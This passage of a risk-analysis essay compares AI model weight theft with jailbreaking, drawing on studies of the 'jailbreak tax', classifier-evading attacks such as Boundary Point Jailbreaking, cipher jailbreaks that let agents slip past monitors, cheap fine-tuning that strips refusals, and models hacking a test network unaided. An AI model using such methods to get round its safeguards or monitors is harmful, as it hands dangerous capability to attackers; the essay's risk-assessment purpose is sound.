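The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 whatever its other scores.

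Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The rule applies the previous section's marginal-risk comparison to individual jailbreaks.

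The axes also help separate the findings above. FAR.AI's jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 would score high on discoverability, because low-effort searches find them. A jailbreak that takes AISI's experts seven hours and stays secret would score low on discoverability, even if it scored high on breadth. Stolen weights aren't a jailbreak, but they are similar to a broad, secret one because they unlock nearly everything and very few people can get them.

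So far the draft covers only cybersecurity, and developers still grade most reports themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that self-grading gives developers a reason to understate what outsiders find, since admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers, so he knows the process well and also has a stake in how it changes. The concern applies to OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI set the criteria for a "qualifying jailbreak".

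### Who can do it

Premise 1 still looks sound for experts. They have broken model after model, usually within hours, and OpenAI expects universal jailbreaks to continue to exist. But the evidence that experts can break models quickly is weaker for late-2026 models than for those from a year earlier.

It also holds for people with little skill, as long as they choose a weakly defended model. FAR.AI says anyone could find the ingredients of some of its successful jailbreaks in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

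It is much less certain that amateurs can jailbreak the strongest models. In one tally on Gray Swan's tracker, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The average success rate across all attempts was 2.8%. People who enter jailbreaking contests are probably better at it than most would-be criminals.

Amateurs can, though, use a universal jailbreak that someone more skilled has found and then published, sold or taught. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. Many people who could never have found a jailbreak themselves may therefore use one that took an expert seven hours to find, at least until the provider blocks it.

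An attacker who gives up on Claude Fable 5 can switch providers and, according to the leaderboard, jailbreak Grok 4.5 for the price of a restaurant meal. But if Grok 4.5 is worse at the task, the model that is easier to jailbreak will also give the attacker less help.

In the earlier formula, switching to a weaker model raises q, the chance of getting every answer, and lowers c, the share of the stolen model's ability that the attacker gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur has a 2% chance of getting everything they need from the strongest model, at 90% of its full ability. Multiplying the two gives 0.018. A 70% chance with a model half as able gives 0.35, so switching is clearly worthwhile. A thief with the strongest model scores 1, about 56 times the first figure but only about three times the second. A skeptic can therefore concede that amateurs rarely break the best-defended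 models and still argue that theft adds little, provided the weaker model is good enough for the task.

For some cyberattacks, going to a weaker provider may not be enough. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to allow some searches for software flaws that other widely available models could also find, and to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. An attacker looking for flaws of the second kind would have to get past Fable 5's safeguards, talk their way into the access program for Mythos, or obtain the weights.

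## Does a jailbroken model work as well and as reliably as an unrestricted one?

Premise 2 is that a jailbroken model is nearly as able as an unrestricted one. Getting past the safeguards does an attacker little good if the answers are wrong, and some jailbreaks do make a model worse. They may surround the question with pages of distracting text, or put it in a code that the model has to work out before it can start on the answer. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears as a result:

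**Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy**

Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that jailbreaks lowered the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Its accuracy fell from 64.6% to an average of 39.1%. The jailbreak tax was therefore 25.5 points, or about 39% of the model's original accuracy.

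That figure probably understates the damage because it includes credit for lucky guesses, which an attacker who needs written instructions can't rely on. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing alone would score about 25%. The model's advantage over guessing fell from 39.6 points to 14.1, a loss of nearly two thirds.

### Early measurements

The term comes from *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Judging whether a bomb design is any good takes an expert, and outside researchers rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided both problems by using harmless questions. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about math or biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers against the key. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school math problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking,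 which the model's own safety training made it refuse.

Across eight jailbreaks, the loss in answer quality ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The largest loss came from an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. How often a jailbreak got past refusals did not predict the quality of the answers.

In one case, a jailbroken model answered a problem about drug shipments with detailed reasoning, but its answer was 7 kilograms and the correct answer was 20. A user who didn't already know the correct answer would have had little reason to doubt the model's.

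One of the eight methods, fine-tuning, is also available to a thief with the weights, and it reduced accuracy very little. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish had similarly found that a fine-tuned Llama model did about as well as before on general tests. A thief should therefore get close to the model's full ability, so the unrestricted model is a fair standard for judging the jailbroken one.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that the jailbreak tax was not lower for larger models. They compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight family from Meta that is now well behind the leading models.

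### Newer models lose less

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion with newer models and a broader set of attacks. They collected 28 jailbreaks, including 19 that used ciphers. Most of the 28 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards for bounties or as professional testers. The researchers tested each jailbreak on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice biology tests. They tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would.

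The average jailbreak tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting, which lets the model reason at length before answering. The table below shows both models' accuracy without a jailbreak and their average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Tax | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (mostly recall) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
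| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science reasoning) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step cloning problems) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

Much of the difference between models comes from the ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model has to decode a question before it can answer it. Size may have made no difference in the earlier study because that study used few ciphers and relied more on attacks that rewrite the request.

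Nearly two thirds of the strongest model's average tax comes from CloningScenarios. Without it, the average would be about 3.5%. The questions in that test are long, and putting them into cipher makes them far longer. The median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens there, against roughly 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests. The model generally lost more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text.

Jailbreaking also lowered scores more on tests of reasoning than on tests of recall. Across all the models, the average tax was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differed in other ways. If the pattern holds, a jailbreaker would lose the most performance when working through an unfamiliar problem and the least when looking up facts, which are also the easiest thing to find without a model.

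The best working jailbreak matters more to an attacker than the average over 28. Here the best was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that AISI introduced in February. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by about 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers and reduced performance by less than 5%. Some complex ciphers also got many requests through, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. The versions of Boundary Point Jailbreaking that evaded the classifier best did not degrade the answers any more than the other versions did.

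Even with an average jailbreak, the strongest model, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, beat the older Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests. An attacker who can find a jailbreak may therefore do better with a jailbroken leading model than with a weaker one that answers freely.

These results are limited to one family of models. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the performance loss measured with them is partly hypothetical. The test questions were also harmless, and the researchers assumed that the loss would be the same on harmful ones. It might be larger, because a jailbreak that only partly works could leave the model giving vaguer answers to dangerous questions than to harmless ones.

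On the other hand, the finding is inconvenient for Anthropic, whose safeguards would look stronger if jailbreaks badly weakened the model. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release. Premise 2 therefore looks sound for single answers: an attacker with one of the best jailbreaks gets nearly everything the unrestricted model knows.

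### Whole tasks

Many attackers would want a model to work as an agent, not just give single answers. An AI agent carries out a long task by itself, running software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It may take hundreds of actions, and the jailbreak has to keep working throughout without causing the agent to make mistakes.

In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology research tasks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, first without a jailbreak and then under each of nine. Because the model was helpful-only, any drop in its score reflects lost ability rather than refusals. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% on average with one, a 40% drop. On the multiple-choice tests, the jailbreaks lowered its score by only 8% to 15%.

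One simple cipher lowered performance by 1.7%, while the worst jailbreak lowered it by 75.6%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also did much worse on the task than on single questions, but the researchers attribute this to how they attached it to the task, a problem an attacker could probably fix.

The 40% figure could be too high or too low. To escape a monitor, an agent using a cipher has to write everything in cipher, but these agents did so in only 28% to 77% of their turns, depending on the cipher. An agent that never slipped into plain text might have done even worse. But the researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for chat, and one designed for agents might reduce performance much less.

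OpenAI's results two months later support that second possibility. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), as reported in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test under a universal jailbreak and 83.6% without one, a relative drop of 0.7%. The tasks involved hundreds of interactions with software tools. AISI's jailbreaks for the model also appeared to preserve its performance on public hacking tests.

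OpenAI had switched off blocking for this comparison. With its safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time, and 0% after OpenAI added protections against it. So nearly all of the protection came from the safeguards around the model rather than from any loss of ability.

*AgentHarm* (2024), an older test, had suggested the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on harmless tasks and, under a jailbreak, 81.9% on the harmful counterparts that it did not refuse. GPT-4o's score dropped further, from 89.9% to 84.2%. However, the test used only one jailbreak, and another AI model did some of the grading.

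The cybersecurity and biology results are hard to compare directly because the models, tasks and jailbreaks all differ. Most likely, a jailbreak built to last through long tasks loses little effectiveness on them, unlike one borrowed from chat. OpenAI needed a very large automated search to build such a jailbreak, although AISI's experts, who had inside information about the safeguards, often built one within hours.

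In the earlier formula, c was the share of the unrestricted model's ability that the attacker gets, and it was 0.9 in the example. The evidence suggests c is about 0.98 for single answers with the best attack. For long tasks it could be anywhere from 0.6, the biology average, to 0.99. At 0.6, the thief would do about 1.7 times as well as the jailbreaker from ability alone. That advantage is real but modest compared with the factor of ten that the thief in the example gained from extra attempts.

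### How small losses add up

A model can score well on single questions and still have a poor chance of finishing a project, just as a 90% chance of getting each answer left only a 12% chance of getting all 20. If a jailbroken model gets each of 20 necessary and independent steps right 97% of the time, it has about a 54% chance of completing the task (0.97^20).

An unrestricted model makes mistakes too. If the thief's model gets each step right 99% of the time and the jailbreaker's 97%, the thief would complete a 20-step task 82% of the time and the jailbreaker 54%, which is a third less often. Over 100 steps, the thief would succeed 37% of the time and the jailbreaker 5%.

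Real agents do not follow this formula closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline, because an agent may recover from an error and one error can make others more or less likely. The evidence is mixed on whether real agents do better or worse than this baseline.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs of up to 20 linked parts. The models completed 93% of the parts when given them separately. They completed 74% of the 20-part jobs, excluding some that no model could do, which is 33 percentage points more than independent errors would predict. The jobs were somewhat forgiving, since few parts strictly depended on earlier ones and a typical successful run made only 14 calls. In 77% of the failed runs, the model did the work correctly and went wrong only in reporting the result, an error that a person watching the agent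 might have corrected.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found the opposite for most of its ten models. Average success dropped from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones, faster than independent errors would explain, apparently because agents tended to build on their early mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which.

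Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need, carries roughly the same risk. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as the task goes on. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the usual data cannot establish this. They record success on different tasks of different lengths, and the long tasks that agents complete may be the easier ones.

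### Retrying, resuming and switching models

Skeptics have a good answer to the 54% figure. An attacker can restart a failed run, go back to the last good step, or give a refused step to another model. How well this works depends mostly on whether the attacker can tell that something has gone wrong.

An attacker can easily spot a refusal and retry. A jailbreak that only just met the 75% standard that Timm and colleagues set for "universal" would run into about seven refusals over 20 steps, if each retry had the same chance as the first attempt. Retrying would take little time, although the refusals would give the provider seven warnings. But retrying doesn't help if the jailbreak fails on the same quarter of requests every time. Safety filters can also repeatedly block innocent users. Wan and colleagues left one model out of their ranking because its provider's safety filter declined 87.8%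 of its runs, although the tasks were harmless, such as repairing a failed request to a simulated online service.

The jailbreak tax causes a different kind of failure, in which the model complies but gets the answer wrong. Starting again can fix this. If each run has a 54% chance of success, three independent runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. In practice the chance is lower, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 83% of cases, repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

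Retrying still helps a great deal on some tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs but only 9 every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. A user who can check the results needs only one good run, so poor consistency mainly adds the expense of extra runs. Both models were tested without a jailbreak, and a thief would face the same inconsistency.

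Going back to the last good step takes much less work than starting over. If both attackers notice every error immediately, a jailbreaker who succeeds 97% of the time at each step needs an average of 20.6 attempts to complete 20 steps, and a thief who succeeds 99% of the time needs 20.2, so the thief has almost no advantage. The following table uses the same invented success rates and assumes that the user can retry a step without limit at the same odds.

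| Share of errors the user catches | Jailbroken model, 97% per step | Unrestricted model, 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% complete the task | 82% |
| Half | 74% | 90% |
| All | 100%, in 20.6 attempts on average | 100%, in 20.2 attempts |

Agents don't reliably check their own work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. In computer security, an attacker can often check the work by running the exploit. In biology, a mistake in the instructions might show up only after weeks of laboratory work, and the attacker might then blame their own technique instead.

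An expert can catch some errors by reading the answer, but also needs the model less. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if only some of its outputs work and picking them out takes expertise. The jailbreak tax is therefore likely to hurt amateurs in biology most and skilled hackers least.

The remaining option is to give a refused step to a different model. That model may be less capable, and the refused step may be one of the hardest. If the second model gets that step right 80% of the time, the chance of completing all 20 steps falls from 54% to 45% when no steps are checked. The attacker also has to give the second model enough of the earlier work to continue, and that material may reveal a purpose that the first provider's safeguards missed.

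## Do the model's limits and real-world obstacles leave little for weights to add?

Even a model that answers every question is little use to someone who fails at the lab work, or who wants something no current model can do. Premise 3 relies on this. Harm depends on the model's limits and on real-world obstacles, which are the same for a thief and a jailbreaker. The earlier formula includes these limits and obstacles in b, the chance that an attempt succeeds given the best help the unrestricted model could offer.

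The model's limits can change faster than the real-world obstacles. A new release can make the best model much more capable in a day, while equipping a laboratory and learning to work in one still take months or years. So premise 3 should fail sooner where the model can do the work itself, as in hacking, than where people have to do the work by hand, as in biology.

### Beginners in a laboratory

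*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, could use a fully equipped laboratory in four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together model much of the work of producing a virus, and could attempt each one as often as they liked. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody got written instructions or help from another person, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

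The main measure was how many people finished a core set of three tasks, and AI made no significant difference to it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall and reached it among regular attenders, although excluding dropouts makes the comparison less fair. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible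 range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.6 times.

That range is wide because hardly anyone finished the harder tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core set. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

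The models ran without safety classifiers, so the AI group's access was closer to a thief's than an ordinary customer's would be. But the models weren't necessarily helpful-only, and trained refusals may still have kept participants from getting some answers.

A trial comparing people who use AI with people who don't also puts an upper limit on how much theft could add. For a given number of attempts, the thief's advantage over a jailbreaker can't be larger than the model's whole contribution, since even a jailbreaker who gets nothing from the model still has the internet. If a novice has a 5% chance of success with the internet alone, and an unrestricted model multiplies that by 1.42, Hong and colleagues' more precise estimate for a typical task, the thief's chance is 7.1%. A jailbreaker who gets 45% of the benefit, as in the earlier one-attempt example, has a 5.9% chance. Theft therefore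 adds about 1.2 percentage points, or about 4.5 if the multiplier is at the top of its plausible range.

The thief in this example does only 1.2 times as well as the jailbreaker, compared with 2.2 times before. Real-world obstacles cancelled out of the earlier ratio because the formula assumed that nobody could succeed without the model. But five people in the trial completed the core tasks without AI. When people can already do something by other means, both the ratio and the difference between the two attackers' results shrink.

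### What written answers can't supply

Both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. They also suggest that beginners may not recognize a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

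Time was also an obstacle. Some procedures took several days, so a person could lose days to a mistake even when they understood it immediately, because a better explanation doesn't make the next attempt any faster.

One of the problems was with the models themselves, which often recommended the wrong materials in a task that involved analyzing genetic sequences. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right materials. A newer model might well do better, and Hong and colleagues point to specialized biology systems that make far fewer such errors.

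An attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and divided it into separate tasks. An attacker would have to buy or steal everything without attracting attention, then get all the steps to work together. For a novice working alone, b is probably well below the roughly 5% of participants who finished the core tasks.

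The trial is less informative about the states and well-funded groups that might manage a theft. Its participants were beginners, while these groups can hire skilled people, who can make better use of a model's help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because both the models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

Anthropic reports that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, one of the newer models, and that the model matched or beat skilled people when given design software but no human help. This is a developer's account of its own product, not a controlled trial, and designing a molecule on a computer is much easier than making one. Still, it suggests that models have become considerably more capable in biology since mid-2025. Anthropic cites this improvement as one reason for extending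 its biology safeguards beyond a narrow set of weapons questions. The other is concern that well-resourced attackers will want help with dangerous research.

### A network that two models broke into alone

A model that hacks runs commands, reads the results and tries something else itself, so it doesn't need anyone to carry out its instructions. If it can do every step, the user's lack of skill stops mattering and most of b depends on the model and the target.

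The clearest evidence is in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practice attacks) that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute planted no weak route for models to find, as it had in some earlier ranges. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards of three OpenAI models and let them try to break in without human help.

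| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. Both Astra models built their own tools and tested their own theories about the network's weaknesses, which the institute hadn't seen models do in its ranges before.

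Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no passwords, they in effect started like an intruder who already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The test therefore showed that the models could take over a well-built network from a favorable starting point, but not that they could stay hidden in a live network or do lasting damage there.

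Active defenders may be the biggest remaining obstacle. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on tests of attacking networks and of finding and exploiting software flaws, but 52% on evasion, the skill that matters most when defenders are watching. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The institute's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, since a network is easier to beat without a security team.

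*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems, rather than simulated ones, during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. An attacker doesn't need a model that can beat the best-defended networks if many others are poorly defended.

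Models are improving quickly in this field. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI finds that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

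GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. As far as the institute's test shows, neither a thief with a copy of Sol nor a jailbreaker could have got into this network, as premise 3 predicts. A thief with a copy of Astra and suitable hardware would get in nearly every time, using a modest amount of computing. A jailbreaker's chances with Astra would depend on how much of that ability they could get past OpenAI's safeguards. So by November, premise 3 was no longer enough to show that stolen weights add little risk.

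The institute added that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so the test may understate what the model can do. This matters more for a thief than for a jailbreaker, because a thief can keep experimenting with the same copy.

### One model, with and without safeguards

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards, which gives a rare view of how much a developer thinks its safeguards matter. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the great majority of sessions, where no classifier was triggered. Nearly all of the difference is in the small share of requests that the classifiers catch.

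On Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. When the company launched Mythos 5 in June, it said that version had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. It warned that models of this class pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", meaning help in causing serious harm that they couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic acted on this judgement when it decided who could use its models. In April it gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organizations that defend important software. Less than three months later it put Fable 5 on general sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said it could release Fable because the new safeguards were robust enough. The model hadn't become weaker, as Anthropic expected users to find Mythos 5 comparable to the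 preview or somewhat stronger. In September it again split access, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

These safeguards also affect legitimate users. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, including harmless ones from researchers who might have paid for a better answer. Anthropic would have little reason to annoy these customers if it thought real-world obstacles would stop nearly every attacker anyway. It benefits from a reputation for building powerful models and handling them carefully, so its view of the danger isn't neutral. But its willingness to give legitimate users weaker answers makes that view harder to dismiss as marketing.

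The comparison overstates what a determined jailbreaker would gain by stealing the weights. Nobody in Anthropic's hacking tests tried to evade the classifiers, so the complete lack of progress applies to a user who asks openly and gives up. Someone who finds a good jailbreak would get results between those of Fable and Mythos. Finding one looked difficult in June, when more than 1,000 hours of outside testing for bounties had produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

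OpenAI has made a similar choice. Thesis9 reports that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on risky cybersecurity help and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it still monitors. Both companies' behavior is more consistent with a high ceiling on model capability than a low one, at least in hacking.

### Who the bottlenecks slow down

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of the argument from obstacles in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research nonprofit. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think slow human and organizational change will limit its effects more than any lack of ability. In medicine, for example, they say AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity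 and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

This gives premise 3 some support when applied to misuse. Like other organizations, a terrorist group has to recruit and train people and buy equipment. It also has to avoid the police, and a better model speeds up only some of this work. Hong and colleagues' participants had good models and a free laboratory, and most still ran out of time.

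But many of the bottlenecks that slow down useful technology are rules and habits that attackers can ignore. A criminal can release malware without the safety testing that a drug company must complete before selling a drug. In hacking, the delays may mainly slow defenders. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as a result.

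Attackers did seem slow to start. By late September, software makers had been issuing fixes at a record rate for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws as of November 3. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Part of the apparent change may come from what the agency counts, since attackers can use AI without exploiting more flaws overall. Still, attackers' slowness, which had been an obstacle through the summer, had begun to fade by the end of November.

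The same attacks also give skeptics some support, because none of them required a stolen frontier model. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access, and exploited only familiar weaknesses. Criminals who make a living from badly maintained networks may be limited by how many targets they can handle, and a model that can break into Zero Energy would be more than they need.

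Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan find that clinical trials slow down new drugs, then ask how to make the trials faster. A cautious developer can similarly ask whether an attacker could get around an obstacle to misuse, perhaps by hiring someone with laboratory experience or by choosing a target with no security team. If so, the low success rate of beginners is weak evidence about what more capable attackers might do with a stolen model.

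They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. This fits the difference between the two fields, since hackers can usually check their results much sooner than beginners in a laboratory can.

Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they favor a broad set of defenses, of which they call resilience the most neglected. Faster software updates and better-staffed security teams would lower b for both thieves and jailbreakers, and would help even if nobody had noticed the theft. But resilience makes theft less of a concern only once it is in place, and many organizations still struggle with basic security.

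### When the ceiling rises

If no available model can help with a harmful task, or if practical obstacles stop everyone who tries, it makes no difference how an attacker got the model. The gap between the two routes widens as b rises. The table below uses the invented attackers from earlier: a jailbreaker who gets three attempts before a ban, with q at 0.5 and c at 0.9, and a thief who gets 30 attempts with the full model. It assumes that the attempts are independent and that neither attacker could succeed without the model.

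| b | Jailbreaker succeeds at least once | Thief succeeds at least once | Gap in percentage points | Extra successes the thief can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 26% | 25 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 96% | 83 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 79% | 100% | 21 | 26 |

In the first row, the thief's large relative advantage hardly matters. When b is 0.1, stealing the weights makes an unlikely success nearly certain. A beginner in biology probably belongs near the top of the table, at least with the models of mid-2025. An attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra against a network like Zero Energy belongs near the bottom, given the same head start and no security team defending the network.

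Skeptics could point to the last row. When b is very high, at least one of three attempts with an unreliable jailbreak will probably succeed, so theft adds less for an attacker who needs only one success. Such an attacker gains most from stolen weights when the task is possible but difficult. For a criminal who attacks one company after another, however, the thief's advantage keeps growing, because every extra attempt is likely to succeed.

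That opening narrows if developers strengthen their safeguards as their models become more dangerous, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk, and now rates both Astra models Critical. A model reaches that category if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so Astra complied about a fifth as often.

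If the jailbreaker's q fell by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.1, their chance of at least one success in the last row would drop from 79% to 22%. The thief's chance wouldn't change, because fine-tuning can remove the new refusals along with the old ones. The gap between the two attackers would therefore grow from 21 percentage points to 78.

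## What can an attacker gain by retraining the model?

Under Premise 3, the model's limits are the same for a thief and a jailbreaker. That holds only if both use the model as its developer left it. A jailbreaker has to, but a thief can train the stolen copy further, for two different purposes.

An attacker can retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals or to make it better at a harmful task than its developer ever made it. Removing refusals adds no ability and only makes the existing ability easier to use. The best jailbreaks nearly match the unrestricted model that results. If retraining added ability, a jailbreak alone would no longer be enough to match it. The evidence that retraining removes refusals is much stronger than the evidence that it adds ability.

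### Removing refusals

In the best-known early result, from 2023, Lermen and colleagues retrained Llama 2 for less than $200. The original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests, and the retrained one refused three. When they tried a simple jailbreak on both models with another set of requests, the original still refused 30% to 50% of them and the retrained one refused none. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, so these figures measure how often the models refused, not how useful their answers were.

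Leading open models are now far larger, but removing their refusals is still cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that people have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days of release. Researchers have also selectively removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

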